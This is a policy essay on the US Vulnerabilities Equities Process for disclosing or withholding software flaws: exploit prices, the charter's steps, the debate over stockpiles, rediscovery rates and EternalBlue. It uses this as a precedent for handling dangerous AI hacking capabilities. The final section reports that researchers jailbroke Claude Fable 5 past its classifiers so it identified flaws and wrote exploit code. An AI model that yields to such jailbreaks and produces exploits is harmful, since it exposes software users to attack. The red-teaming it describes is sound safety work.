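# The Vulnerabilities Equities Process as a precedent for disclosing or withholding dangerous AI capabilities

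## How the US government decides whether to disclose a software flaw

The Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) is how US government agencies decide what to do about a software flaw that they know of and the software's maker does not. They can tell the maker, who can then fix the flaw for every user, or they can keep it secret and use it to break into the computers of foreign governments, criminals and military opponents. The process dates from about 2010 and was secret for its first years. AI developers and governments now face a similar decision when a model turns out to have a dangerous capability, meaning something it can do that could cause severe harm if misused. They have to decide who may know of the capability and who may use it.

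Suppose a company makes a router used by small offices and medical clinics, and its login page accepts any password longer than 400 characters. If the company doesn't know about the flaw, and so has no fix for it, the flaw is called a zero-day. An exploit is code or a technique that uses a flaw to break into or control a system, such as a program that takes over the router by sending an overlong password. A patch is an update that removes the flaw, and it protects only the owners who install it. An equity is an agency's stake in the decision whether to disclose the flaw. The FBI may want to read the traffic of a ransomware gang that uses this router, while the Department of Homeland Security wants to protect the clinics' routers from the same gang. A patch released to protect the clinics could also lock the FBI out of the gang's router.

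### Where the flaws come from

Agencies find flaws themselves, pay contractors to look for them, and learn of some from allied governments. They also buy them from researchers, often through brokers, which are companies that buy and resell zero-days or exploits. Governments are the best-paying customers in this market.

Crowdfense is one such broker. It dates from 2017 and, according to SecurityWeek's *Research Firm Offers $3 Million for iOS, Android 0-Days*, tests and improves what researchers bring it before offering the result to "a carefully selected group of global institutional customers". In 2019 its top price was $3 million, as SecurityWeek recalled in *Company Offering $30 Million for Android, iOS, Browser Zero-Day Exploits*. By 2024 the company had set aside $30 million for purchases and was offering between $10,000 and $9 million apiece. The upper end was for full chains, sets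 of exploits that together take complete control of a device. SC Media's *Crowdfense expands exploit acquisition program* listed these offers:

| Target | Crowdfense's offer, 2024 |
|---|---|
| iPhone (iOS) | $5 million to $7 million |
| Android phone | up to $5 million |
| iMessage or WhatsApp | $3 million to $5 million |
| Safari browser | up to $3.5 million |
| Chrome browser | up to $3 million |

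These are advertised prices, and nobody outside the trade knows how often brokers pay them. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), a compilation that grades price evidence by its reliability, ranks broker lists near the bottom because they show only offers. The $20 million that the Russian broker Operation Zero has advertised is also only an offer. There is better evidence that the FBI paid the firm Azimuth $900,000 to open the iPhone of one of the attackers in the 2015 San Bernardino shooting.

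The buyer pays largely for secrecy. Once the maker learns of the flaw and patches it, the exploit stops working on every updated device, so a leak can destroy the value of a seven-figure purchase. Government customers therefore insist on exclusivity and pay the highest individual prices for it, according to *What Is a Bug Worth?*, a guide to the trade. Software makers' own bug bounties, which reward people who report flaws, pay faster but far less, and end in publication. When a sale is not exclusive, a researcher who hopes to sell the same flaw again will want each customer to sign a non-disclosure agreement, as the security newsletter Zero Day explains in *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*. These agreements matter a good deal to the Vulnerabilities Equities Process.

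### From secret policy to public charter

The National Security Agency (NSA), which does much of the government's hacking, never wanted to keep every flaw it found secret. *After the Flood* (Healey and Daniel, 2026) describes some as so dangerous that the agency wanted to warn the software's maker. Officials worked out an interagency procedure in 2008 and 2009 and wrote it into a first charter in 2010, but most agencies did not follow it. Michael Daniel, who co-wrote that article and was President Obama's cybersecurity adviser, told Zero Day that until 2013 only the NSA was reviewing flaws, using its own internal procedure, and that the cases were not reaching the National Security Council, the president's forum for security policy.

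The public learned of the process in April 2014 because of Heartbleed, a flaw that had been in OpenSSL, a code library that websites use to encrypt their traffic, for two years. Bloomberg News reported that the NSA had known about Heartbleed and exploited it. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the intelligence agencies, denied this and disclosed that a formal review existed to support its denial. The office said the process was "biased toward responsibly disclosing such vulnerabilities" unless there was a clear national security or law enforcement need. This was the first public statement of a default towards disclosure, but officials made it while defending themselves against the Bloomberg report, and outsiders had no document to check it against.

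The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued for the document and obtained a redacted copy in 2016. Civil liberties groups criticized the process described in the readable parts because only government agencies took part in the decisions and nobody outside those agencies supervised them. Later that year, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked a set of NSA attack tools. Calls for openness followed, and the Trump administration responded by publishing a new charter on 15 November 2017, as Dark Reading reported in *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017).

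The *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), the government's charter for these decisions, is still the main public account of how they are made. It makes the public's interest in cybersecurity the primary aim, so agencies are to disclose flaws unless there is a "demonstrable" and overriding interest in using them for lawful intelligence, law enforcement or national security purposes.

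### One flaw, step by step

In the router example, an FBI examiner going through equipment from a ransomware case notices that the router's login page lets in anyone who enters a long enough password. The flaw is new and not publicly known, so it qualifies for review. The FBI sends the process's executive secretariat a description of the flaw, the names of the products that contain it and a recommendation to restrict the information, because the bureau would like to use the flaw against the gang.

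The NSA is the executive secretariat, which keeps the records and runs the calendar. It has one business day to notify the other participants and ask whether any of them has an equity. An agency that claims one must say within five business days whether it agrees with the FBI. Homeland Security disagrees because of the clinics. The two agencies and the secretariat then have seven business days to seek a consensus. Together, these stages can take up to 13 business days, or a little over two and a half weeks.

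Should the talks fail, the participants draw up options for the Equities Review Board, the interagency body that decides contested cases. It meets monthly, or sooner if a case is urgent. The members come from:

- the Office of Management and Budget, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the Central Intelligence Agency
- the Departments of the Treasury, State, Commerce and Energy
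- the Department of Justice, including the FBI
- the Department of Homeland Security, including the Secret Service
- the Department of Defense, including the NSA, Cyber Command and the department's Cyber Crime Center

The NSA therefore administers the process and also has a stake in the outcome. Its representatives speak for both its eavesdropping side and the side that protects government networks, which can favor opposite decisions. The router's maker and the clinics have no representatives.

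An annex to the charter sets out what the board should weigh. On the defensive side, members ask how widely people use the product, how much they rely on it, and what an intruder could do with the flaw. They also consider how likely rediscovery is, meaning that someone else independently finds a flaw its first finder has kept secret. Another question is whether users will install the patch, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program, work out what the update repaired, and attack everyone who has not installed it. If clinics rarely update their routers, disclosure could leave some of them worse off for a time.

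The board weighs this against the flaw's value for intelligence, policing or military operations. Members ask whether the agencies have another way to reach the same target and whether disclosure would expose a source or method. Two further categories cover the damage to relations with industry and with other countries if they learned that the US government had known about the flaw.

The annex lists questions to consider but gives no weights or scoring rule. Katie Moussouris, who once led security strategy at Microsoft and later advised the government's Cyber Safety Review Board, doubts that anyone could write a reliable rule. She told Zero Day that even Microsoft struggles to judge the risk from a flaw in its own products, because it can count its direct customers but cannot easily trace the resellers and manufacturers who have built its code into medical devices or banking machines. The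 board that decides on disclosure has to make the same estimate within weeks, for products of every kind, with less information than the companies that make them.

The board can also choose a course between telling the maker everything and telling nobody. It can send advice on protection to selected organisations without describing the flaw, or share the details with US and allied agencies at a classified level. It can let the FBI use the flaw but limit how. It can also inform the maker by "indirect means", a phrase the government has not explained. For the router, the board might have Homeland Security advise clinics to switch off remote login while the FBI investigates, though a careful reader could guess from that advice where to look for the flaw.

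If the members cannot agree, they vote. The result is a preliminary determination. An agency with an equity can contest it by notifying the secretariat, which escalates the dispute through the National Security Council's process. If no agency contests the determination, it becomes final.

If Homeland Security wins, the FBI tells the router's maker about the flaw, preferably within seven business days, and gives the secretariat a copy of what it sent. The FBI does this because it is presumed to know the most about the flaw. The security industry usually practices coordinated disclosure, which means telling the maker privately first and publishing after a set time for repair. The FBI is then supposed to follow up. If the maker refuses to act or acts too slowly, the FBI reports back, and the government can look for other ways to reduce the danger.

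If the FBI had won, the flaw would have stayed secret for the time being. The board reviews each restricted flaw every year until it decides to disclose it, the flaw becomes public, or a patch removes it. Zero Day describes a faster process for emergencies. If an agency learns that criminals or a foreign state are exploiting a restricted flaw, it must tell the secretariat, and the members then have one business day to decide whether to disclose it.

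### What escapes the process

All of this applies only to flaws that enter the review, and some stay out for harmless reasons. When government researchers find a flaw and already plan to report it quickly, there is no decision to make. Badly configured devices also stay out, because a configuration mistake by the owner does not count as a vulnerability.

The serious gap is that the process exempts from review any flaw that an agency has promised to keep secret, whether to a seller in a non-disclosure agreement or to a foreign government in a memorandum of understanding. Under the charter, such promises can limit what the government may disclose. An agency must still report these flaws to the board's chair and tell the other members how many it has excluded.

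The San Bernardino iPhone case shows that the exemption can keep a flaw out of review entirely. The FBI announced in 2016 that it would not submit the method for review, saying it had bought the use of the tool without the rights to the technical details and so did not know enough about any underlying flaw for a meaningful review. An agency that wants to be sure of keeping a capability has a reason to buy it under restrictive terms, and a seller with other customers has a reason to offer them. It is not publicly known whether agencies do this deliberately. Even if none do, the terms of a private contract still settle a question that the charter assigns to ten departments and offices.

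### What the numbers show

For years the government cited a percentage as evidence that it favours disclosure. In 2015 the NSA stated that it had historically disclosed more than 91% of the vulnerabilities that went through its internal review and affected products made or used in the United States. The rest included flaws that makers had fixed before the agency told them and flaws it kept for national security reasons. The figure is little evidence of how the interagency board behaves, since by Daniel's account the NSA had been reviewing flaws alone for much of that period. It also doesn't measure how long the agency kept a flaw before disclosing it. A flaw that the NSA exploited for four years and then reported counts the same as one it reported in the first week.

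Congress later required the Director of National Intelligence, under title 50 of the U.S. Code, to report each year to the congressional intelligence committees how many vulnerabilities agencies submitted, how many the government disclosed and how many it excluded from review, by category. The report is classified, but an unclassified appendix must give the number disclosed and how many of those are known to have been patched. A 2022 amendment requires the director to publish the appendix.

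One appendix is public, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's single-page *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*. It lists 39 flaws disclosed in fiscal year 2023, of which 29 were new submissions and 10 were reconsiderations from earlier years. The number patched is unknown because the intelligence community does not collect it, which is odd, since under the charter the disclosing agency should check what the software's maker does. Zero Day reported in early 2025 that the duty to publish dates back to 2018 and that the appendices for the other years were missing. No later appendix appears to have come out since.

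The 39 disclosures are not enough to confirm or refute the older claim without the number of flaws submitted. If the board disclosed 91% of new submissions, then the 29 new disclosures imply that agencies submitted about 32 flaws and the board withheld three. If agencies submitted 300, the board disclosed under a tenth of them. The ten reconsiderations are more informative because they prove that the government was holding at least ten flaws from previous years and that the annual review sometimes reverses a decision to withhold. They do not show how long the agencies had used those flaws, or whether the board changed its mind because somebody else had started exploiting them.

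The votes are secret too. An aide to Senator Ron Wyden, who published the page, complained to Zero Day that the public cannot tell how many decisions are unanimous, how often the agencies that attack networks outvote those that defend them, or how many cases end in an appeal.

### A policy that a president can change

Almost nothing in the process is required by law except the duty to report. The charter is executive policy, which an administration can rewrite. An intelligence agency that significantly changes how it decides which flaws to submit must tell the intelligence committees within 30 days, but it does not need their consent. Jason Healey, a Columbia University researcher and Daniel's co-author, told Zero Day that he could easily imagine the default reversing, so that agencies withhold a flaw unless there is a reason to disclose it.

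Britain's signals-intelligence agency, GCHQ, runs a similar Equities Process that also favors disclosure by default, and it published the details in 2018. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge independent of GCHQ, has been responsible for overseeing the process since 2022. The American process has no equivalent overseer.

Pressure to revise the US charter has grown in 2026, mostly because AI is changing how fast people find flaws. Healey and Daniel argue that the government must change how it retains vulnerabilities because AI will soon uncover many more of them. Ofonagoro (2026) reports in *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* that governments could have fewer usable exploits. The two predictions are compatible. If software makers and rival governments all search with similar tools, the board could have many more flaws to consider while each one stays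 secret for less time. A monthly meeting followed by an annual review would be slow for both the larger number of flaws and the shorter period of secrecy.

In August 2026, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence recommended a bill that addresses part of this question in its *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Section 710 of the bill would have the NSA's director evaluate whether the process is good enough at identifying AI vulnerabilities, and report back. The provision covers only security flaws in AI systems, so it would leave open who should decide about a model that works as its developer intended and can find hundreds of zero-days.

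## The dispute over keeping software flaws secret

The charter makes disclosure the default, and hardly anyone in the American debate wants agencies to disclose nothing, but people disagree about the exceptions. Former intelligence officials argue that a limited stock of secret flaws protects more people than it endangers. Their critics reply that a flaw in common software endangers everyone who runs it, and that the agency that gains most from keeping a flaw secret is badly placed to judge the danger of doing so.

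### The case for keeping some flaws

Rick Ledgett, deputy director of the NSA from 2014 to 2017, wrote *No, the U.S. Government Should Not Disclose All Vulnerabilities in Its Possession* (2017) a few months after he left. He called full disclosure "tantamount to unilateral disarmament". He wrote that agencies use their hacking tools every day to protect troops, identify threats to Americans overseas and break up terrorist plots, and that giving the tools up "would cost lives". He also argued that other governments would keep secret the flaws they knew about whatever the United States did, and that allies would start to doubt whether they could trust it with theirs.

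Ledgett also doubted that disclosure would protect as many people as its supporters expect. Some organizations don't budget for updates. Others have customized their software so heavily that a patch might break it, and people with pirated copies may be unable to install one. He thought attackers who lacked one flaw would have used another.

Rob Joyce, then the White House cybersecurity coordinator, also spoke of unilateral disarmament when he introduced the public charter in the White House's *Improving and Making the Vulnerability Equities Process Transparent is the Right Thing*. He also rejected withholding everything, and said he knew of no country that discloses every flaw it finds. Joyce argued that because the United States cannot see what its rivals are finding, its disclosures are unlikely to close the holes they use. This doesn't follow, because officials who cannot see their rivals'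 flaws don't know how many overlap with their own. Joyce needs the further premise that software contains so many flaws that two separate searches seldom find the same one.

Dave Aitel and Matt Tait, security consultants who had both worked for intelligence agencies, thought the process already disclosed too much. In *Everything You Know About the Vulnerability Equities Process Is Wrong* (2016), they pointed out that police need a zero-day to open a locked iPhone, read an end-to-end encrypted message or locate someone using the anonymity network Tor. For spies, hacking replaces work that used to endanger human sources. Aitel and Tait argued that agencies with fewer flaws to exploit would fall back on riskier methods or on mass collection, which is worse for the privacy of innocent people. They directed this last point at the civil liberties groups that want more disclosure.

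Aitel and Tait especially opposed a popular compromise in which an agency would use a flaw for a short time and then report it. They estimated that an agency needs about two years to make full use of a new flaw. Reporting it afterwards can also expose old operations. For example, the NSA might use a Windows flaw to enter the network of a Russian ministry that keeps a recording of all its traffic. Once Microsoft publishes a patch and a way to recognize the attack, the ministry can search its recordings, find the break-in and trace any software the NSA left behind. The same danger arises whenever the Equities Review Board decides at an annual review to disclose a flaw that an agency has already used.

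Aitel and Tait accepted that some flaws are too dangerous to keep, such as one in software that Americans use often and adversaries rarely use. But they saw little benefit in reporting flaws one at a time, since most breaches in the United States involve no zero-day. Just Security's *The Vulnerability Equities Process Should Consider More than Intelligence Community Needs* replied that Aitel and Tait had judged the process mainly by its cost to intelligence work, when the process exists to weigh that work against other interests.

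### The case for disclosing nearly all of them

The security technologist Bruce Schneier, by contrast, favors fixing flaws. "We should patch almost every vulnerability we find", he wrote in *Hacking Team, Computer Vulnerabilities, and the NSA*, because defense matters more than offense. In 2013, a review group that President Obama appointed after Edward Snowden's leaks also recommended that the government generally ensure that zero-days are quickly blocked.

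Schneier's position rests on the fact that the governments the United States spies on buy the same software as American companies, as New America's *Which Cyber Side Are You On?* points out. If the NSA keeps a Windows flaw secret to spy on a foreign ministry, American hospitals that use Windows remain vulnerable too. Ledgett would answer that many of those hospitals would not have installed the patch. Even so, disclosure lets hospitals decide whether to patch a flaw they would otherwise not know about.

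Susan Landau, a professor of cybersecurity policy, is more concerned with who decides whether a flaw stays secret. She wrote in *Under the Radar* (2014) that the NSA "has always had two functions", signals intelligence (breaking into other people's communications) and communications security (protecting those of the United States). She describes how the agency warned IBM in the 1970s that Soviet agents were listening to its executives' calls, and she calls its later efforts to secure private networks "useful and admirable".

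Landau complained that the NSA's spying side undid some of that work. The Snowden documents indicated that the NSA had placed an apparent backdoor in Dual EC-DRBG, a random number generator for encryption that the government's own standards institute recommended. Landau thought this confirmed the review group's finding that the agency's spying and defensive functions "conflict more fundamentally than before". The group wanted to move the defensive side into a separate agency. Landau thought that was unlikely to happen, partly because each side learns from the other, but she concluded that the NSA was "the wrong institution" to advise telecommunications companies on security.

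The NSA was instead preparing in 2016 to bring its offensive and defensive sides closer together. Chris Inglis, a former deputy director of the agency, told FCW (2016) that this would not make it more inclined to withhold flaws, but nobody outside the government can check his prediction.

Landau and three co-authors reported, also in 2014, how the conflict affected individual flaws. When the defensive side wanted a flaw repaired, the spying side often asked for a delay. The defensive side could tell the maker if the vulnerable system was used mostly in the United States and in small countries unlikely to harm the United States. Otherwise, it usually had to delay telling the maker. The co-authors relied on a single interview with an unnamed person, though the account fits Michael Daniel's recollection that the NSA was then reviewing flaws alone.

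The other agencies on the Equities Review Board reduce the conflict created by the NSA's dual mission, but the NSA also administers the process. Landau criticized the dual mission before this administrative role was widely known, but her criticism applies to the role as well. She judged the NSA better than any other part of the government at finding flaws in communications systems, so the other board members probably depend on its technical advice about flaws it wants to keep secret.

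Landau accepts some use of flaws. She and the same co-authors argued that police should wiretap by hacking through existing flaws, because the alternative was a law forcing companies to build wiretapping access into internet services, which would create new flaws for everyone. The police would have to report each flaw to the maker promptly, at the latest once they had a working exploit, but could keep using it until the maker had written a patch and the suspect had installed it. In an emergency, they would have an extra 48 hours to ask a court for permission to delay the report until the wiretap was in place. Landau and her co-authors wanted Congress to impose this duty to report, since the Justice Department would otherwise be writing rules for its own investigators.

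This is close to the compromise that Aitel and Tait rejected, but it covers only law enforcement. A drug dealer is unlikely to have years of recorded network traffic to search when a patch comes out. Aitel and Tait's objection is much stronger for espionage, so a rule that suits the FBI may not suit the NSA.

### How soon others find the same flaw

The NSA calls advantages that rivals lack "nobody but us", or NOBUS. In a paper for the Hoover Institution, Ben Buchanan explains that some come from American companies' hold on the world's data and others from the agency's mathematicians and supercomputers. A software flaw counts as NOBUS if an adversary is unlikely to find it. Keeping such a flaw secret does the public little harm as long as nobody else finds it, so how often others rediscover flaws matters a great deal to both sides.

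Two studies from 2017 tried to measure how often outsiders find flaws that someone else is keeping secret. One of them, *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, examined about 200 exploits obtained from a private group that had built them and kept them secret, and checked whether the underlying flaws had since become public. On average, a flaw stayed out of public view for 6.9 years after the group found it. Outsiders found about 5.7% of the flaws in a stockpile each year.

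In *Taking Stock*, Trey Herr, Schneier and Christopher Morris instead collected about 4,300 flaws that people had reported in widely used products, including the Chrome and Firefox browsers and the Android phone system, and counted how often more than one person had reported the same flaw. They estimated a rate of 15% to 20% a year, around three times RAND's estimate.

The difference compounds when an agency keeps a flaw for several years. If others find a share *r* of the flaws each year, and *r* never changes, the share they find within five years is:

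1 − (1 − *r*)⁵

| Yearly rediscovery | Found within five years | Out of 50 secret flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (RAND) | 25% | 13 |
| 15% (Herr and colleagues, low) | 56% | 28 |
| 20% (Herr and colleagues, high) | 67% | 34 |

At RAND's rate, an agency that keeps a flaw secret for five years will probably still be the only one to have found it, but at either of the higher rates, someone else will probably have found it too.

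The assumption of a constant rate is doubtful. The rate could fall if outsiders find the easy flaws early and only hard ones remain, or rise suddenly if someone develops a new search technique. RAND's figures don't fit a constant rate, since a steady 5.7% a year would mean an average wait of about 17 years, not 6.9. The table is best read as an illustration of how much depends on the yearly rate.

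The studies differ mainly because they sampled different flaws. RAND's flaws came from specialists who were looking for ones that would last. Herr and his colleagues studied products that thousands of people search, often for bounties and with similar tools. They could include a flaw only if somebody had found and reported it, so their sample leans towards flaws that are easy to find. RAND's method has the opposite bias because it misses rediscoveries that are kept secret. If a rival agency had found one of the 200 flaws and kept quiet, there would be no public trace, and RAND would have counted the flaw as still secret.

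An NSA stockpile probably resembles RAND's sample more closely, because experts chose both for secret use. The true rate for such flaws is probably higher than 5.7%, but neither study can show by how much. A post on the blog Cybersecpolitics (2017) took the RAND result to mean that adversaries find America's flaws "sometimes, but not often". That was a fair reading in 2017, but both studies predate AI models that can search code for flaws. These models have almost certainly pushed the rate up.

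Neither rate measures harm, which depends on who else finds the flaw. If a researcher finds the NSA's flaw and reports it, the agency loses a tool and everyone else gets a patch. If a criminal finds it first, the victims are exposed because the NSA kept the flaw secret.

### Whether the secrets stay secret

A rival can also steal knowledge of a flaw. EternalBlue exploited a Windows flaw that let an attack spread between computers without anyone clicking on anything. According to Schneier's *Why the NSA Makes Us More Vulnerable to Cyberattacks*, the US government, most likely the NSA, found the flaw before 2014 and used it for years without telling Microsoft.

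The NSA warned Microsoft after learning that someone had stolen the exploit, EternalBlue, Fortune (2017) reported. On 14 March 2017, Microsoft released a patch for the versions of Windows it still supported. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue a month later. On 12 May, the WannaCry ransomware used it to spread around the world and hit Britain's National Health Service badly. NotPetya, a destructive attack that began in Ukraine, followed in late June. Fortune (2019) attributed WannaCry to North Korea and NotPetya to Russia, and put the cost in the billions.

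Defenders of the NSA reply that the patch was available before either attack. Ledgett stressed that the victims were running software its makers had already corrected or replaced, and that most of NotPetya's damage came from stolen passwords and other credentials, not from the exploit. His example for WannaCry, the obsolete Windows XP, was a poor choice because most infected machines ran Windows 7, as a reader noted in the comments on Schneier's *More on the Vulnerabilities Equities Process* (2017). But Microsoft still supported Windows 7 and had patched it in March, so Ledgett's main point holds.

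The release of a patch before WannaCry is only a partial defense of the NSA. Owners had 59 days to install it, and Axios noted that some have good reasons to wait, since an untested update can disrupt specialized software and hardware. Had the NSA reported the flaw in 2013, owners would have had about four years, and many of the old machines would have gone out of use by the time of the attack. The ACLU objected that the agency could have had the flaw fixed at any time in those years but acted only when its own systems had been compromised. But earlier disclosure would have meant losing the intelligence the NSA gathered with EternalBlue. Only people with access to that intelligence can judge whether it was worth the risk.

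Buchanan, Russell and Sulmeyer (2017) wrote in *The Real Lesson from the WannaCry Ransomware* that the attack showed the stakes of the disclosure debate "but more importantly the limits". Disclosure did not protect computers whose owners had not installed the patch. But slow patching is also a reason to disclose early, because a stolen exploit keeps working on unpatched computers long after the software's maker has fixed the flaw.

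Peter Williams's case shows that one trusted employee can leak secret exploits. Williams, an Australian who had worked for his country's signals-intelligence agency, was general manager of Trenchant, a unit of the American defense contractor L3Harris. Trenchant builds exploits for the US government and its allies. It grew partly out of Azimuth, the firm that unlocked the San Bernardino iPhone for the FBI, according to *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia* (Uren, 2025).

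Between 2022 and 2025, Williams stole at least eight exploits or parts of exploits and sold them to a Russian broker. CyberScoop identified the broker as Operation Zero from details read out in court. The broker advertises that it sells only to countries outside NATO and counts the Russian government among its customers. Dataconomy reported that Williams received $1.3 million in cryptocurrency for tools that could reach millions of devices. He estimated his employer's losses at $35 million.

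Williams pleaded guilty to two counts of stealing trade secrets in October 2025. In February 2026 a federal judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison and ordered him to forfeit $1.3 million, a house and other property, according to Help Net Security's *Ex-L3Harris executive sentenced to 87 months for selling stolen cyber-exploit trade secrets* (2026). The same day, the US Treasury put sanctions on Operation Zero and its founder, according to *Inside the story of the US defense contractor who leaked hacking tools*.

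The rediscovery studies do not account for theft. The Russian buyer obtained eight exploits without having to find the flaws, so it did not matter how hard they were to find. Theft also tends to expose many flaws at once. Cybersecpolitics noted in 2017 that defenders usually catch exploits in use one at a time, whereas recent leaks had been "wholesale". An agency could correctly estimate the chance of rediscovery for every flaw it holds and still lose a whole collection in a single theft. Ledgett's own condition for keeping flaws was that agencies "adequately safeguard them", which the NSA and Trenchant both failed to do.

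### How many flaws the government holds

The size of the collection affects how much a thief could take. *The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (2016), based on six months of research by Jason Healey and a team, concluded that the NSA probably held only dozens of zero-days. "I was shocked", Healey told the Defcon hacker conference, because he had assumed there were hundreds. He had worked from interviews, public documents and budget information, and had "moderate confidence" in the result (Fortune, 2016).

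Healey's estimate is compatible with the other figures. Suppose the NSA held 50 flaws and each lasted the 6.9 years RAND found. It would have to keep about seven new ones a year to maintain its stock. If it disclosed 91% of the flaws it reviewed, as it claimed, it would be reviewing about 80 a year. Aitel and Tait wrote of "hundreds of vulnerabilities a year", which is higher, but not drastically. The lifetime comes from another group's flaws and the disclosure rate from the NSA's own claim, so this calculation can't confirm Healey's estimate.

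Joyce took the same view a year later. He predicted "breathless claims of 'massive stockpiles'" and promised that annual reports would help refute them. The one public appendix omits the number of flaws kept secret, so it supports neither Joyce nor his critics.

A total in the dozens would weaken the claim that the NSA hoards every flaw it finds. It would also make Ledgett's comparison of disclosure to disarmament more plausible, since disclosing a few dozen flaws could leave the agency with almost none. The total is a weaker guide to the danger to the public, because Healey's figure excludes flaws held by other agencies and contractors such as Trenchant, and because even a single exploit, such as EternalBlue, can cause widespread harm.

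## Proposals and rules for disclosing or withholding dangerous AI capabilities

Suppose an AI company is testing a new model, and the model finds the password flaw in the clinics' router and then breaks into a dozen other products. The company has to decide whether to tell the router's maker about the flaw. It also has to decide whether to tell anyone, such as the government, hospitals or rival developers, that a model can now do this, and whether to release the model and to whom.

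People often confuse these three decisions. For example, the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) describes a new federal clearinghouse as a way to screen AI models before release, but the clearinghouse is meant to get software flaws patched. The VEP covers only the reporting of flaws that a government agency knows about. Its charter would apply if the NSA used the model to find the router flaw, but not if the company found it, in which case the security industry would expect the company to practice coordinated disclosure. The CVE Program, which catalogs publicly known flaws, wants AI developers to notify a product's maker before making a flaw public and to propose a fix where they can.

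An AI developer can disclose what a model can do without releasing the model to the public, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic's model Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown software flaws. Anthropic gave it only to a fixed set of companies that run critical infrastructure, through Project Glasswing, so they could repair their systems before attackers had a similar tool. This is staged access, which means giving a capable model to chosen defenders before, or instead of, the public. According to the Stimson Center, Anthropic also donated money and free use of the model for security work, and promised a set of cybersecurity recommendations.

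Most companies with access to Anthropic's hacking model were soon searching their internal systems for flaws, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026). The NSA was also testing the model, although the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over its safeguards. OpenAI was offering its hacking model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to governments in the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. Both companies chose who got access, and the federal government had no procedure for reviewing their choices.

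### What Executive Order 14409 provides

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), uses only cyber capabilities to determine which models it covers. The ability to help someone design a pathogen would not bring a model under the order.

The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian networks, 60 days to develop a classified test of hacking ability. They also had to find the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes this determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. It is not entirely clear whether "determination" means setting the threshold or applying it to a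 particular model, but nobody else makes the final decision on either.

Developers take part voluntarily and can ask whether a model in development crosses the threshold. They can also help the government choose the "trusted partners" who will receive it early, and can give agencies access for up to 30 days before those partners get it, down from 90 days in earlier drafts, according to Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*. The agencies' 30 days therefore end before the first outside defenders see the model, which could be well before the public does. The order does not let agencies block a release, and one clause expressly bars reading it as authority for compulsory licensing.

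The order has few rules on what agencies may do with a model during those 30 days. Agencies must accept "appropriate" terms on confidentiality, security, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. The order neither allows nor forbids the NSA to search for flaws that it could later exploit. Such a flaw would normally go to the Equities Review Board, but a loosely written nondisclosure agreement with the AI developer could keep it out of review, as agreements with exploit sellers already can. There is no public evidence that anyone intends this, but the order doesn't prevent it.

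The order doesn't require agencies to publish anything. They share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", and the test is classified. A developer can't appeal a designation, and a standard closing clause prevents it from relying on the order to sue.

Officials finished the detailed framework by the 1 August deadline but did not release it. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that only the threshold is classified, so officials are choosing to withhold the rest. People who attended briefings told Axios for *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) that it covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly. By their account, it leaves out open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and nobody can recall. Models under review stay in high-security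 environments with detailed access logs, and officials from several offices take part. The White House had still not published the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June, a week after the order, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to its Glasswing partners. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block requests for help with hacking. Amazon researchers then found a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets around such safeguards, and Amazon alerted the White House.

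On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed export controls on both models. The controls barred Anthropic from providing them to any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees, according to the America First Policy Institute's paper on how the best AI capabilities could evade government scrutiny. The institute is a think tank aligned with the administration. Anthropic had about 90 minutes' notice, according to Quartz (2026). It couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it cut everyone off. The programmer Willison (2026) tracked his access with a script and found that it ended at 6:59 that evening, Pacific time.

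Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) is the fullest account of the jailbreak, though the company had an interest in minimizing it. Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested could also write the same exploit code, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. If those tests were sound, the export controls kept almost nothing from attackers, since an American export order cannot withdraw a Chinese model. The administration has not published its own assessment.

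Commerce relaxed the controls in two steps, restoring Mythos 5 to a group of US organizations on 26 June and lifting the remaining restrictions on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. Between the two steps, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding. The Commerce Department's testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, considered both extraordinarily strong, which is hard to reconcile with treating the old ones as an emergency.

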